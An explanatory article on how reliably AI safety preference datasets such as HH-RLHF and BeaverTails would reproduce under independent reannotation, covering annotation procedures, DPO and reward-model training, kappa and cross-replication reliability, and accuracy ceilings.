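# Would safety preference datasets survive independent reannotation?

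## What safety preference labels record and what it means for them to survive

A safety preference dataset is a collection of human judgments about which of two responses from an AI system is less harmful or more useful. Each entry, called a preference pair, contains a prompt (a user's message or the conversation up to that point) and two responses. The data files list the response an annotator marked as better as "chosen" and the other as "rejected". A judgment about harm is called a harmlessness label, and a judgment about usefulness is called a helpfulness label. Developers train the language models behind chatbots on these pairs so that the models decline dangerous requests and answer ordinary ones well. They also set some pairs aside to score models.

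The best-known public example is HH-RLHF, which the AI company Anthropic released in 2022. "HH" stands for helpful and harmless, and "RLHF" for reinforcement learning from human feedback, a way of training models on human judgments. *Beyond the Safety Bundle* (Chehbouni, Colaço Carr and colleagues, 2024), an audit of the dataset, counted more than 1,000 citations and more than 200 models trained on it. Researchers still use it. The experiments in *Multi-Objective Exploration and Preference Optimization via Mutual Information* (2026) use HH-RLHF and a sample of PKU-SafeRLHF, a later dataset from Peking University.

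In HH-RLHF, one person labeled each item once. Independent reannotation means collecting new labels for the same items from people who have not seen the original ones. How many of the new labels would match the originals depends a good deal on what question the first annotators were answering, and the main datasets differ more on this than one would expect from their shared vocabulary.

### How Anthropic collected HH-RLHF

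In *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Bai, Jones et al., 2022), paid online workers held live conversations with language models, most of which had 52 billion parameters. At each of the model's turns, the worker saw two possible responses and picked one. The conversation continued from that response, and the worker wrote the next message. A typical conversation yielded about four comparisons.

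Workers also indicated how strongly they preferred their choice. Bai and colleagues discarded comparisons with the weakest available preference and weighted the rest equally, so the dataset has no ties and a moderate preference counts as much as a strong one. This filtering probably also removed many of the pairs that a second annotator would have been most likely to reverse.

For the helpfulness part, workers asked for advice or help with a text-based task and picked the more helpful and honest response. Under the longer written instructions, which included examples, workers were not supposed to reward invented websites, invented statistics or chatter that delayed the answer. They were supposed to expect a polite refusal when someone asked for help with something highly inappropriate.

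For the harmlessness data, workers "red-teamed" the model, meaning they tried to provoke it into bad behavior, and at each turn they picked the *more harmful* response. Their instruction screen was titled "Make an AI Assistant Say Bad Things". In the released files, the response they picked is labeled as rejected and the other as chosen. The chosen response is therefore only the one the worker found less harmful, and as Chehbouni and colleagues stress, it may still be harmful.

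Anthropic deliberately left harm undefined because Bai and colleagues wanted to test training techniques, not prescribe values. They let workers interpret helpfulness and harmlessness "as they see fit", and hoped that variety and the wisdom of the crowd would make the data as useful as a smaller, more heavily checked dataset. But about 20 workers had produced roughly 80 percent of the data when Bai and colleagues drew up a list of preferred workers. They chose among those workers by the quality of their writing, not by whether their labels matched anyone else's.

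Bai and colleagues had workers review each other's conversations, but agreement between writer and reviewer was a poor guide to quality, partly because workers who took on difficult topics got lower agreement scores. Reannotation is also harder because a second annotator only reads the transcript, whereas the first wrote the conversation and knew what the request was for.

The finished collection has about 118,000 helpfulness comparisons and 44,000 harmlessness comparisons. Nearly all of the harmlessness pairs show responses from the project's earliest model, and the public harmlessness data come only from that stage, according to Anthropic's description of the released files. Many helpfulness pairs show responses from later, better models. Bai and colleagues expected good responses to be harder to tell apart, so the newer helpfulness labels may well be less repeatable than the older ones.

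### Datasets that add a safe/unsafe label

A group at Peking University built two datasets in a different way. *BeaverTails* (Ji, Liu and colleagues, 2023) presents the first, for which a small open model answered red-teaming questions from earlier collections and about 70 full-time annotators judged the results in two stages. The annotators wrote no conversations themselves.

In the first stage, an annotator checked one question and its answer against 14 categories of harm, such as violence, privacy violation and self-harm, and labeled the pair "safe" only if it posed no risk in any of them. A pair with a dangerous question could therefore count as safe if the answer removed the risk. In the second stage, annotators saw several answers to the same question, with their safety labels, and ranked them once for harmlessness and once for helpfulness. They could not rank an unsafe answer above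 a safe one for harmlessness; under the guidelines, doing so was a "logical error".

The researchers adopted the two stages after having annotators do everything in one pass for the first two weeks. Annotators and researchers disagreed so much about what makes an answer harmless that a large portion of the rankings was unusable. They disagreed about marijuana legalization and gun control, among other topics, and about whether a wrong answer counts as harmful. Splitting the judgment into yes-or-no questions raised agreement in quality checks by about 15 percent. Annotators also had to match at least 90 percent of the research team's answers on an entrance test, and the researchers sent back batches that fell below 90 percent agreement with their own judgments. These steps make the labels more consistent, but they also tie them to one research group's reading of harm, which a new team would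 have to learn before it could reproduce the labels.

The larger BeaverTails release has 333,963 safety labels on 99,734 distinct question-answer pairs, an average of just over three per pair, from different people. Unlike HH-RLHF, it therefore records how several annotators judged the same item. It also has 361,903 comparisons for each of the two rankings.

PKU-SafeRLHF (Ji, Hong and colleagues, 2024), the successor, has 19 harm categories and three levels of severity. It contains 265,000 question-answer pairs with safety labels and 166,800 comparisons. Some comparisons rank helpfulness and harmlessness separately, and others ask for one overall preference that trades them off. The separation matters because the two rankings can disagree. In one published example, a user asks how to break into a government database, and both answers describe ways of doing it. Both are labeled "unsafe" at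 the highest severity, but the annotators preferred the first answer for helpfulness and the second for harmlessness.

Two features of PKU-SafeRLHF affect what a repeat could show. GPT-4, a language model from OpenAI, proposed safety labels with a written analysis, and annotators refined their judgments in the light of it. Two people might then agree because both followed the same suggestion. Annotators could also withdraw pairs, including those where the choice rested purely on taste, those that needed expert knowledge, and those with nearly identical responses. A low reversal rate on what remains would not carry over to a dataset that kept such pairs. (The reversal rate is the share of pairs for which the second labeling prefers the response that the first rejected.)

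"Helpful" means different things in different datasets. HH-RLHF workers were supposed to value a polite refusal of a highly inappropriate request. BeaverTails annotators were supposed to ignore law and morality when ranking helpfulness, so a more detailed plan for a crime counted as more helpful. Someone who relabeled HH-RLHF under the BeaverTails guidelines would therefore reverse some helpfulness labels that were correct under the original guidelines.

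### How a label enters training

The usual method starts by training a reward model, a model that gives each response a numerical score. It relies on a formula from 1952 named after the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry, which turns two scores into the probability of a preference:

$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \frac{e^{r(x,y_1)}}{e^{r(x,y_1)} + e^{r(x,y_2)}} = \sigma\big(r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2)\big)$$

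Here $x$ is the prompt, $y_1$ and $y_2$ are the two responses, and $r(x,y)$ is the score of response $y$ to prompt $x$. The left-hand side is the probability that a person prefers $y_1$ to $y_2$. The logistic function, $\sigma(z) = 1/(1+e^{-z})$, turns any number into a probability. The probability depends only on the difference between the scores. Equal scores give 0.5, a one-point lead for $y_1$ gives 0.73, and a three-point lead gives 0.95.

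Training adjusts the scores until the recorded choices become as probable as possible. With $y_w$ for the chosen response and $y_l$ for the rejected one, it minimizes the average of

$$-\log \sigma\big(r(x,y_w) - r(x,y_l)\big)$$

over all pairs. A language model then writes responses, the reward model scores them, and reinforcement learning shifts the language model toward responses with higher scores, with a penalty for straying too far from where it began.

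Direct preference optimization, or DPO, takes a shorter route. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, showed mathematically that the language model's own probabilities can play the role of the score. In place of $r(x,y)$ they put

$$\beta \log \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)}$$

where $\pi(y \mid x)$ is the probability that the model in training gives to response $y$, $\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)$ is the probability under a fixed copy from before this training, and $\beta$ is a constant that controls how far the two may drift apart. The same loss then trains the language model directly. *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) credits the method with much simpler implementation, since it needs neither a separate reward model nor reinforcement learning.

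In both methods, reversing a label swaps $y_w$ and $y_l$, so the update raises the worse response and lowers the better one. The update is also larger when the current scores fit the label badly. Suppose a model has learned from other pairs to score the better response two points higher. A label that agrees gets a weight of $\sigma(-2)$, or 0.12, and a label that disagrees gets $\sigma(2)$, or 0.88. A single label that contradicts the general pattern therefore has a larger effect than one that confirms it, although many ordinary labels can outweigh it.

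Training on the Peking University datasets also uses the safe/unsafe label. Alongside a reward model for helpfulness, Ji and colleagues trained a "cost model" on the BeaverTails harmlessness data. It learns to give the more harmful of two answers the higher cost, and to give unsafe answers a cost above zero and safe answers a cost below zero. Changing a safety label would move the boundary between safe and unsafe even if every ranking stayed the same.

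The Bradley-Terry formula implies that annotators will sometimes disagree. If each annotator independently prefers $y_1$ with probability $p$, two annotators disagree with probability $2p(1-p)$. This probability is 39 percent when the two responses' scores differ by one point and 9 percent when they differ by three. The standard training method therefore already assumes frequent reversals on close pairs. Reversals become a problem when they are more frequent than the scores imply, or when they mostly go in one direction.

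### Four ways to collect the labels again

Asking the same people again after some time measures intra-annotator agreement, also called test-retest agreement. Their values and background stay the same, and their understanding of the task mostly does too, but their attention, mood, memory and opinions can change. If annotators reverse many of their own labels, we can't reasonably expect new annotators to agree closely with the originals.

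Relabeling by new people with the same instructions is closest to the everyday sense of replication. It measures inter-annotator agreement and tests whether a dataset depends on who made it. For HH-RLHF, however, the same instructions do not guarantee the same standard, because the harmlessness task did not define harm. BeaverTails had a detailed written guide, but its annotators also discussed their questions with the researchers almost daily, and no document fully preserves those discussions. A faithful repeat would also need to hide the first-stage safety labels, because they determine how a safe answer ranks against an unsafe one before the new annotator starts.

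Researchers may also change the instructions or the answer format, for example by defining harm, allowing ties, or asking whether each response is acceptable instead of which of two is worse. The results can be informative, but they address a different question. If a new annotator calls both responses in an HH-RLHF pair harmful, that doesn't contradict the old label, which records only that one response was judged less harmful than the other.

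Finally, a language model can take the annotator's place. *Constitutional AI* (2022), also from Anthropic, was an early example of using a model's feedback to train for harmlessness. More recently, researchers have asked language models to decide whether a recorded label is wrong. Reannotating with a model is cheap, but it seldom changes only the annotator. *Parameter Efficient Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2024) prompts its harmlessness judge to check whether a response is offensive or discriminatory, aids a dangerous or illegal act, or gives consequential advice "without modesty or care". The judge answers yes or no about a single response, whereas HH-RLHF workers compared two responses and had no such list. If the judge and a worker disagree, the cause could be the model, the definition of harmlessness or the format, and the disagreement alone does not show which.

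### Label error and label variation

A reversed label may mean that someone made a mistake or that two people read the same pair differently. Two invented pairs show the difference.

Suppose a user asks whether bleach and ammonia make a good cleaning mixture. One response warns that the mixture gives off toxic gas, and the other recommends it for stubborn stains. The annotator is supposed to pick the more harmful response, but they have spent the morning picking the more helpful one and click on the warning out of habit. The dataset then lists the dangerous advice as less harmful. This is a label error because the label is wrong under the instructions the annotator was given.

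In the second example, a user who sleeps badly asks whether to try marijuana. One response declines to discuss drugs, while the other explains the evidence, the risks and the legal position, and suggests seeing a doctor. One annotator finds the refusal less harmful because it cannot encourage anyone to use marijuana. Another prefers the explanation because the user may try marijuana anyway and would be better informed. Without a definition of harm, both can defend their choice, so their disagreement is label variation.

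In the second pair, the first annotator's choice would become an error under the BeaverTails guidelines, under which an answer with facts, legal grounds and advice is safer than a bare refusal. Whether a label is wrong therefore depends on the instructions as well as on the pair. When instructions are vague, fewer labels count as errors and more count as variation. Anyone reporting an "error rate" for HH-RLHF has to say whose rules define the errors. Identifying an error requires comparing the label with the instructions, and often knowing the annotator's reasons. A second label isn't enough, because the second annotator can make a mistake as easily as the first.

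### Percent agreement and kappa

Percent agreement is the share of items that get the same label twice. For preference pairs without ties, it is 100 percent minus the reversal rate. Suppose that annotators label 100 pairs, each with a response A and a response B in random order on the screen, and that new annotators label them again:

| | Second labeling prefers A | Second labeling prefers B | Total |
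|---|---|---|---|
| First labeling prefers A | 40 | 10 | 50 |
| First labeling prefers B | 20 | 30 | 50 |
| Total | 60 | 40 | 100 |

The two labelings match on 40 + 30 = 70 pairs, so percent agreement is 70 and the reversal rate is 30 percent. Some of those matches would have come about by luck. Kappa, in the version for two labelings known as Cohen's kappa, corrects for this:

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

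The observed agreement $p_o$ is 0.70. The chance agreement $p_e$ is the agreement expected between two unrelated labelings with the same totals. Both labels would be A with probability 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.30 and both would be B with probability 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.20, so $p_e$ is 0.50. Kappa is then (0.70 − 0.50) / (1 − 0.50) = 0.40, which means the observed agreement is two fifths of the way from chance to perfect agreement.

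Correcting for chance agreement matters more when one label dominates. If two annotators each call 90 percent of answers unsafe, they will agree on 82 percent of them by chance, so 85 percent agreement is barely better than chance. A dataset's safe/unsafe labels can therefore have higher percent agreement than its preferences but a lower kappa.

The file format can also lead to an error in calculating kappa. If someone codes the labels as "chosen" and "rejected" instead of A and B, the first labeling always favors "chosen". Chance agreement then equals observed agreement, so kappa is zero however well the annotators agree.

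### What can survive

The 30 reversals in the table are individual labels that did not survive. Whether individual labels survive matters most to someone who uses single pairs as a test or wants to know what people think of a particular response.

A dataset's overall proportions can change less than its individual labels. In the table, 30 labels changed, but the share of pairs that favor A rose only from 50 to 60 percent because 10 reversals away from A partly offset 20 toward it. If 15 labels had changed in each direction, the share would have stayed at 50 percent. Similarly, many labels in the larger BeaverTails release could change while the share labeled unsafe stayed at 55 percent.

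A trained model's behavior depends only indirectly on any single label, because the model learns from thousands of similar pairs and scattered reversals may largely cancel out. But reversals that follow a pattern will not cancel out. If new annotators consistently preferred explanations where the old ones preferred refusals, a model trained on the new labels would presumably refuse less, even if most labels stayed the same.

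Published claims differ in how much relabeling they could survive. Ji and colleagues report for BeaverTails that a model trained on separate rankings beat the original model on harmlessness in about 83 percent of comparisons, against 69 percent for a model trained on a single mixed ranking, with GPT-4 as the judge. That difference could survive many reversed labels if the reversals weakened both training sets about equally. Bai and colleagues' claim that their reward scores predict how often people will prefer one response to another is more vulnerable. It depends on those people resembling their crowdworkers, and reannotation would test that condition. Claims about rare harms are fragile because BeaverTails has few examples of categories such as child abuse and animal abuse. A few dozen changed labels there could overturn a conclusion while barely changing the dataset's overall agreement.

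## What agreement statistics predict about a second collection

Dataset makers rarely collect a full set of labels twice, but many have several people label the same items and publish how often those people agreed. The agreement rate can serve as a forecast of a second collection. Suppose that, of all the people who might have labeled a preference pair, a share $p$ would choose response A. Two of them, picked at random, disagree with probability $2p(1-p)$, so they make the same choice with probability

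$$p^2 + (1-p)^2$$

Now suppose that one of the two annotators supplied the original label and the other was hired years later. If the new annotator comes from the same pool and works under the same conditions, the expected match rate between the old and new labels, averaged over all pairs, is still the agreement rate. The expected reversal rate is 100 percent minus that.

The forecast assumes that annotators are interchangeable and work independently. It will probably be too optimistic if the first annotators shared a supervisor or compared notes, or if the second group comes from somewhere else. It also predicts only whether labels will match, not whether they are right. *Data Annotation as Measurement* (Harvey, Koenecke and Kizilcec, 2026), a review of 132 publications on annotation quality, warns that annotators can agree because they all misread a concept or an ambiguous instruction in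 the same way. A likely example comes from HH-RLHF, where Bai and colleagues noticed that their workers often preferred responses containing web addresses that did not work, although the workers were supposed to reward honesty. Two workers who both believe an invented address is real will agree, and a third may well make the same mistake.

### Published agreement rates

For the larger BeaverTails release, Ji and colleagues report that annotators agreed on 81.68 percent of safe/unsafe labels, 62.39 percent of helpfulness preferences and 60.91 percent of harmlessness preferences. If these are the chances that two annotators agree, a second collection would change about 18 percent of the safety labels and reverse about 38 percent of the helpfulness preferences and 39 percent of the harmlessness preferences. With 361,903 comparisons of each kind, roughly 136,000 helpfulness preferences and 141,000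 harmlessness preferences would reverse. Two people choosing at random would agree on half of the comparisons, so kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, is only about 0.25 for helpfulness and 0.22 for harmlessness, compared with about 0.63 for the safety labels.

However, Ji and colleagues give neither a formula for these rates nor the number of annotators per comparison. The rates could also be the share of comparisons on which three annotators all agreed. When three people split two to one, one of the three possible pairs still agrees, so unanimity on 60.91 percent of comparisons would mean that two annotators agree on about 74 percent. The expected reversal rate for harmlessness would then be 26 percent instead of 39. Agreement between two people is the more usual meaning, but the difference is large enough that anyone citing the figure should mention the ambiguity.

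The harmlessness agreement rate is surprisingly low under either interpretation, given that annotators had to rank safe answers above unsafe ones. If they worked from the same safety labels, they would have agreed on every comparison between a safe and an unsafe answer. Agreement on the remaining comparisons may therefore have been even lower.

These rates are also hard to reconcile with the 90 percent agreement that the research team required before accepting a batch. If each annotator matched the researchers' own choices on 90 percent of comparisons, two annotators could differ on at most 20 percent, because whenever they differed, at least one of them would also differ from the researchers. The 90 percent must have measured agreement on something easier. Perhaps it mostly covered safety labels, or perhaps the researchers judged whether a finished label was acceptable, which is a much weaker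 test than choosing for themselves.

*Safe RLHF* (2023), from a sibling project of BeaverTails, shows a similar gap between agreement and approval. Its annotators agreed on 69.00 percent of helpfulness preferences and 66.53 percent of safety preferences, yet researchers approved at least 90 percent of the labels they inspected. When annotators gave a single overall preference instead, agreement fell to 61.65 percent and approval to below 80 percent. For PKU-SafeRLHF, Ji and colleagues had GPT-4 check 20 percent of the labels and accepted batches with a pass rate of at least 80 percent. Human reviewers then sampled 10 percent and required a pass rate of at least 85 percent. None of these pass rates predicts how many labels would survive independent reannotation.

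HH-RLHF has only one label per comparison, so it has no agreement rate among annotators. The nearest substitute is a check in which Anthropic's researchers labeled about 320 comparisons from the test data. They agreed with the crowdworkers on about 63 percent, which Bai and colleagues call poor by the standards of similar projects. With a sample of 320, the margin of error is about five points. Bai and colleagues also suspect that the sample was unrepresentative, since their reward model was several points less accurate on it than on the full test set. The researchers may also have applied different standards from the crowdworkers, so the 37 percent disagreement may not all be ordinary inconsistency. Still, this disagreement remained after Bai and colleagues had discarded the comparisons on which workers expressed the weakest preferences.

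More recent datasets report higher figures, though often for easier material. *PrivacyAlign* (Tamber, Puri and colleagues, 2026) collected judgments from 599 people on 1,350 pairs of actions by AI agents, such as emails that might reveal a user's private details. Annotators agreed on 78.1 percent of preferences (kappa 0.61) and on 78.4 percent of labels for whether a response leaked sensitive information (kappa 0.56). But the dataset included only pairs for which a majority of three language models agreed on the better response, and that screening probably removed many pairs on which people would have disagreed. Annotators could also revise their answers after reading an AI-written comparison of the two responses, so a repeat without that comparison might match less well.

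PrivacyAlign also shows how a respectable agreement rate can conceal labels that seldom repeat. Annotators marked whether each response omitted information the task needed, and they agreed 75.8 percent of the time, but kappa was only 0.12. Tamber and colleagues attribute the low kappa largely to the rarity of the label, which annotators gave to 16.5 percent of responses. At that rate, chance alone would produce agreement of about 72 percent. Kappa is still the better guide to whether the "omits" labels would survive reannotation, because the agreement rate and the label's frequency imply that when one annotator marked an omission, a second did so only about 27 percent of the time.

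Agreement in two smaller samples from 2026 is about the same as for PrivacyAlign's preferences or a little lower. *Paved with True Intents* (2026) reports a kappa of 0.55 for harmful/safe labels on 225 prompts, which were borderline by design because they came from cases a strong safety classifier had gotten wrong. In *SHARD* (2026), three crowdworkers compared 50 pairs of responses for helpfulness and reached a kappa of 0.48. *Improving alignment of dialogue agents via targeted human judgements* (2022) found similar agreement, with people agreeing on the best of three responses 67 percent of the time, where random choice would give 33 percent. They agreed less on whether a response broke a subtle rule, such as the one against microaggressions.

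### From agreement to an error rate

An obvious remedy for unstable labels is to hire more annotators and take a majority vote. Whether this works depends on why the annotators disagree. Assume first that every comparison has one correct answer and that each annotator independently gets it wrong with the same probability $e$. Two annotators agree when both are right or both are wrong, so the agreement rate $a$ is

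$$a = (1-e)^2 + e^2$$

Solving for $e$, and taking the solution below one half, gives

$$e = \frac{1 - \sqrt{2a - 1}}{2}$$

For the BeaverTails harmlessness agreement rate of 0.6091, $e$ is about 0.27, so on these assumptions roughly a quarter of the labels are wrong. A repeat would reverse more of them, 39 percent, because a mistake in either labeling can cause a mismatch.

A majority of three annotators is wrong when at least two of them are, which happens with probability $3e^2 - 2e^3$, or about 0.18. Two independent majorities of three would therefore match on about 71 percent of comparisons. This rises to 79 percent with five annotators in each group and 88 percent with nine.

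But the same agreement rate can also arise if 22 percent of comparisons are so clear that everyone gives the same answer, and people choose at random on the other 78 percent. Two annotators then agree on all of the clear comparisons and half of the others, which is 22 + 39 = 61 percent. Voting doesn't help in this case, because the majority of three random choices is no more predictable than a single one.

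| Annotators per comparison, in each collection | Match if errors are equal and independent | Match if 78% of comparisons are coin tosses |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 61% | 61% |
| 3 | 71% | 61% |
| 5 | 79% | 61% |
| 9 | 88% | 61% |

We therefore can't determine from a 61 percent agreement rate, or even from three labels per comparison, whether more annotators would stabilize the labels. With three annotators and two options, the share of unanimous answers follows from the agreement rate, so it would be 41 percent in both cases. The two cases differ only when a fourth label is added. Four annotators would split evenly on 23 percent of comparisons if errors were equal and independent, and on 29 percent in the coin-toss case. A reannotation study would benefit from collecting at least four new labels on some of the pairs.

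Real datasets presumably lie between these extremes, with some obvious comparisons, some slight preferences and some near-ties. Some evidence suggests that near-ties are common, although it comes from general prompts about knowledge, reasoning and mathematics, not from safety data. For *Reward-Robust RLHF in LLMs* (2024), trained in-house annotators and people hired from the general public judged the same 209 pairs of responses and could call a pair equal. The two groups gave the same verdict on 70 percent of pairs and opposite preferences on only 4.5 percent. On the rest, one group preferred a response and the other called the pair equal. Without the option of a tie, both groups would have had to choose, and many of those choices could easily have gone either way.

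Even where voting makes new labels more accurate, it cannot correct the original labels in a dataset like HH-RLHF. With an error rate of 27 percent, the old labels would match the majority vote of three new annotators on about 65 percent of comparisons. Unlimited new annotators would raise this only to 73 percent, because 27 percent of the old labels would still be wrong.

### Cross-replication reliability

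These predictions assume that the new annotators come from the same pool as the old ones. Annotators in one group can agree with each other and still disagree with another group. *Cross-replication Reliability* (Wong, Paritosh and Aroyo, 2021) therefore proposes cross-kappa, a version of kappa that compares each label only with labels from the other collection. It is the main measure of cross-replication reliability, or xRR.

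Suppose collections X and Y cover the same $n$ items, each with a fixed number of labels per item. Take one item, pair each of its X labels with each of its Y labels, and find the share of these pairings in which the labels differ. The average over all items is the observed disagreement:

$$d_o = 1 - \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i}\sum_{k} f_{ik}\,g_{ik}$$

Here $f_{ik}$ is the share of item $i$'s labels in X that fall into category $k$, and $g_{ik}$ is the same share in Y. Their product is the share of pairings in which both labels are $k$. Next, pair every X label with every Y label regardless of the item. The share that differ is the disagreement expected by chance:

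$$d_e = 1 - \sum_{k} F_k\,G_k$$

where $F_k$ and $G_k$ are the shares of category $k$ among all the labels in X and all the labels in Y.

Cross-kappa is then

$$\kappa_x = 1 - \frac{d_o}{d_e}$$

With one label per item in each collection, cross-kappa is the same as Cohen's kappa.

A low cross-kappa can mean that the two groups have different standards, or merely that the people within each group disagree a lot. To separate these, Wong and colleagues divide by the agreement within the groups:

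$$\text{normalized } \kappa_x = \frac{\kappa_x}{\sqrt{\text{IRR}_X}\,\sqrt{\text{IRR}_Y}}$$

Inter-rater reliability (IRR) here means the kappa among annotators within one collection. If two collections have internal kappas of 0.45 and 0.50 and a cross-kappa of 0.40, the normalized value is 0.84, so most of the apparent gap between the two groups of annotators comes from inconsistency within each group. In a perfect replication, the cross-kappa equals both internal kappas and the normalized value is 1, however low those kappas are.

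Wong and colleagues tried the method on almost four million judgments of facial expressions. Annotators in Mexico City, Budapest and Kuala Lumpur watched short videos and marked which of 30 emotions they saw, using the same platform and the same form. Each city supplied up to two annotators per video. The results varied enormously from one emotion to another:

| Emotion | Cities | Kappa within each city | Cross-kappa | Normalized |
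|---|---|---|---|---|
| Love | Mexico City, Kuala Lumpur | 0.60, 0.67 | 0.60 | 0.96 |
| Sadness | Mexico City, Budapest | 0.51, 0.52 | 0.47 | 0.91 |
| Awe | Mexico City, Budapest | 0.12, 0.12 | 0.08 | 0.69 |
| Contemplation | Mexico City, Kuala Lumpur | 0.05, 0.75 | 0.04 | 0.19 |
| Contentment | Mexico City, Kuala Lumpur | 0.45, 0.64 | −0.03 | −0.06 |

Contentment is the most worrying case for anyone who relies on agreement statistics. Annotators agreed moderately well within Mexico City and within Kuala Lumpur, but there was no agreement beyond chance between the two cities. Someone with only the Mexico City data would have seen a kappa of 0.45 and no sign of this disagreement. For awe, cross-kappa was also very low, but so was agreement within each city, and the normalized value suggests that the two cities interpreted the word in fairly similar ways.

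The normalized figure becomes unreliable when internal agreement is close to zero. For the label "shame", the comparison between Mexico City and Kuala Lumpur gives 2.31, which makes no sense as a degree of similarity. The value is so high because the calculation divides by a figure based on Mexico City's kappa of 0.02.

For HH-RLHF, researchers could calculate cross-kappa from one new label per comparison, but normalizing it would require at least two labels per item in both collections. The 63 percent agreement between Anthropic's researchers and its workers corresponds to a cross-kappa of about 0.26. If both groups had internal kappas near 0.26, they would be applying much the same standard inconsistently. If both had internal kappas of 0.6, the normalized value would be only 0.43, and the groups would differ substantially in what they considered helpful or harmless. The published labels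 fit either explanation. For BeaverTails, a new collection with a cross-kappa of only 0.22 for harmlessness could be a perfect replication.

### Repeats at different times and with different people

Inel, Draws and Aroyo (2023), in *Collect, Measure, Repeat*, gathered nine datasets that researchers had annotated more than once and applied the same measures to all of them. They found only a handful of such repeats in the literature. The intervals and the annotators varied:

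- For five datasets, 15 annotators per video picked out the relevant people, places, events or other concepts in short news broadcasts. Researchers repeated the task twice, at least three months apart each time, and let the same people return.
- New annotators sorted 20 product reviews by type of complaint, and others sorted 20 tweets about disasters into nine categories, in five rounds a week apart. At least 68 people labeled each item in each round.
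- Annotators rated how similar 353 pairs of words were, once around 2001 and twice about 20 years later on a different platform.
- The facial-expression data gained a fourth round, with an international group of annotators.

In the news, product review and disaster tweet tasks, totals over many people were predictable even though individual answers often weren't. Agreement in the news task was low in every round, from 0.25 to 0.44 on Krippendorff's alpha, a relative of kappa. But the share of annotators who called a concept relevant barely changed, with correlations between rounds of 0.85 or higher for all five datasets, and agreement across rounds was about the same as agreement within them. For the product reviews, alpha ranged from 0.20 to 0.41, but Inel and colleagues found no significant difference between the majority answers in any two rounds. The disaster tweets had higher agreement,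 from 0.59 to 0.72, and were also stable.

That is encouraging for datasets with many annotators per item, but safety datasets have one to a few. Even with many annotators, stable averages do not guarantee stable choices. In the coin-toss case above, with 15 annotators per comparison, vote shares would correlate at about 0.8 between collections because the clear comparisons dominate the correlation, but the majority choices would match on only 61 percent of comparisons.

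In the product-review results, alpha was 0.41 in the first week and 0.20 in the fourth, even though the reviews, instructions and platform were the same. A published agreement rate is a single measurement, and another week's annotators might have produced a very different one.

The word ratings changed most for pairs such as "Maradona" and "football", which the first annotators rated as closely related but which scored very low two decades later. "Arafat" and "peace" changed in the same way. The two later rounds correlated at 0.95 with each other and at 0.84 and 0.87 with the original. The platform and the type of annotator changed along with the date, so this comparison cannot show how much of the shift was due to time alone. Still, overall correlation can be good even when ratings change completely on items tied to public figures and events, which also come up in safety data.

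Changing the annotators had the clearest effect in the facial-expression task. The international group had the lowest internal agreement of the four groups, at 0.13, and its labels generally matched the other groups' labels less well. Inel and colleagues conclude that researchers should not expect diverse annotators to produce one coherent set of labels for such a task. They recommend using separate pools, each made up of annotators with similar backgrounds, and comparing the results.

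None of the nine datasets contains judgments of harm, and none asks people to choose between two responses. Sorting tweets into categories resembles the first stage of BeaverTails, in which annotators checked answers against a list of harms. The tweet labels were stable, which suggests that labels of this kind could repeat well. Reading emotions in faces is closer to the harmlessness task in HH-RLHF, because in both, annotators apply an everyday concept without a definition, and their background may affect what they see. New annotators from another country might largely reproduce the old standard for harm, as with sadness, or fail to, as with contentment. The result could well depend on the content, with more agreement on bomb-making instructions than on jokes about religion.

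### The ceiling on a reward model's measured accuracy

Developers usually test a reward model on preference pairs kept out of training. Its accuracy is the share of those pairs in which it gives the chosen response the higher score. Since some of the recorded choices would change if annotators labeled the pairs again, even a perfect model would score below 100 percent.

On preference pairs, a model can agree with annotators more often than they agree with each other. If 70 percent of people prefer response A, two annotators agree 58 percent of the time, but a model that always predicts A matches a randomly chosen annotator 70 percent of the time. The model can learn the majority view from many examples, while each person's labels also reflect their own quirks. The common view that agreement between annotators is roughly the upper limit for a model, which is the main hypothesis of *Multilingual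 Twitter Sentiment Classification* (2016), is therefore too strict for preference pairs. *Counting on Consensus* (James, 2026), a guide to agreement measures, also reports advice against treating agreement as a hard limit. *The Illusion of AI Expertise Under Uncertainty* (2026) describes an earlier study in which models scored 67 percent on a standard accuracy measure and humans scored 57 percent.

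There is nevertheless a limit. The best possible model always picks the response that most annotators would pick. For an agreement rate $a$, its expected accuracy lies between

$$a \quad \text{and} \quad \frac{1 + \sqrt{2a-1}}{2}$$

For BeaverTails, the best achievable accuracy would be between 61 and 73 percent for harmlessness and between 62 and 75 percent for helpfulness. The lower figure in each range applies if all disagreement comes from comparisons where annotators are equally likely to choose either response, and the upper figure applies if all comparisons are equally hard.

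Ji and colleagues report accuracies above both ranges, at 74.37 percent for harmlessness and 78.13 percent for helpfulness. The agreement rates may measure unanimity among three annotators, which would raise the upper limits to about 85 percent and remove the conflict. The test may also have been easier than it looked. Ji and colleagues trained and tested these models on the smaller BeaverTails release, where a single person labeled each answer, and they derived the comparisons from rankings of several answers to the same question. If someone ranked A above B and B above C, a model trained on those two comparisons could infer that A beats C without learning anything about how other people would judge them.

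When a model beats the ceiling by more than the margin of error, *Bias-Corrected Ceilings of Emotion Predictability from Human Label Variation* (2026) sensibly treats this as a sign that the ceiling is too low, that test labels leaked into training or that the two figures come from different procedures, not as superhuman performance. It also divides each item's annotators into two groups, using one to estimate the ceiling and the other to score the model.

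*TASTE* (2026), a dataset of preferences between graphic designs with five raters per pair, shows why this division matters. It gives 74.1 percent as one ceiling on accuracy and calls anything above 78 percent suspect. The 74.1 percent is the average share of raters who sided with the majority, so each rater helps form the majority they are compared with, and five raters choosing at random would average about 69 percent.

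Unstable labels also make the differences between models look smaller. If test labels are wrong with probability $e$, and the errors have nothing to do with the model's own, a model that is right on a share $t$ of pairs has a measured accuracy of

$$e + (1-2e)\,t$$

With $e$ at 0.27, a model that is right 93 percent of the time scores about 70 percent, and a ten-point improvement in real accuracy raises the score by less than five points. In the coin-toss case, a ten-point improvement on the clear comparisons raises the score by only about two points. A test set of 1,000 pairs could easily miss a gain that small, because its margin of error is about three points either way.

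## What people found when they re-examined the labels

The published agreement rates for HH-RLHF and BeaverTails suggest that new annotators would reverse roughly a quarter to two fifths of the recorded preferences. Only a few researchers have tested this by giving old pairs to new annotators, and most of them changed the question. Some let annotators reject both responses, while others asked only whether the chosen response was acceptable. Few of their results are reversal rates, though they are often quoted side by side as evidence of "bad labels".

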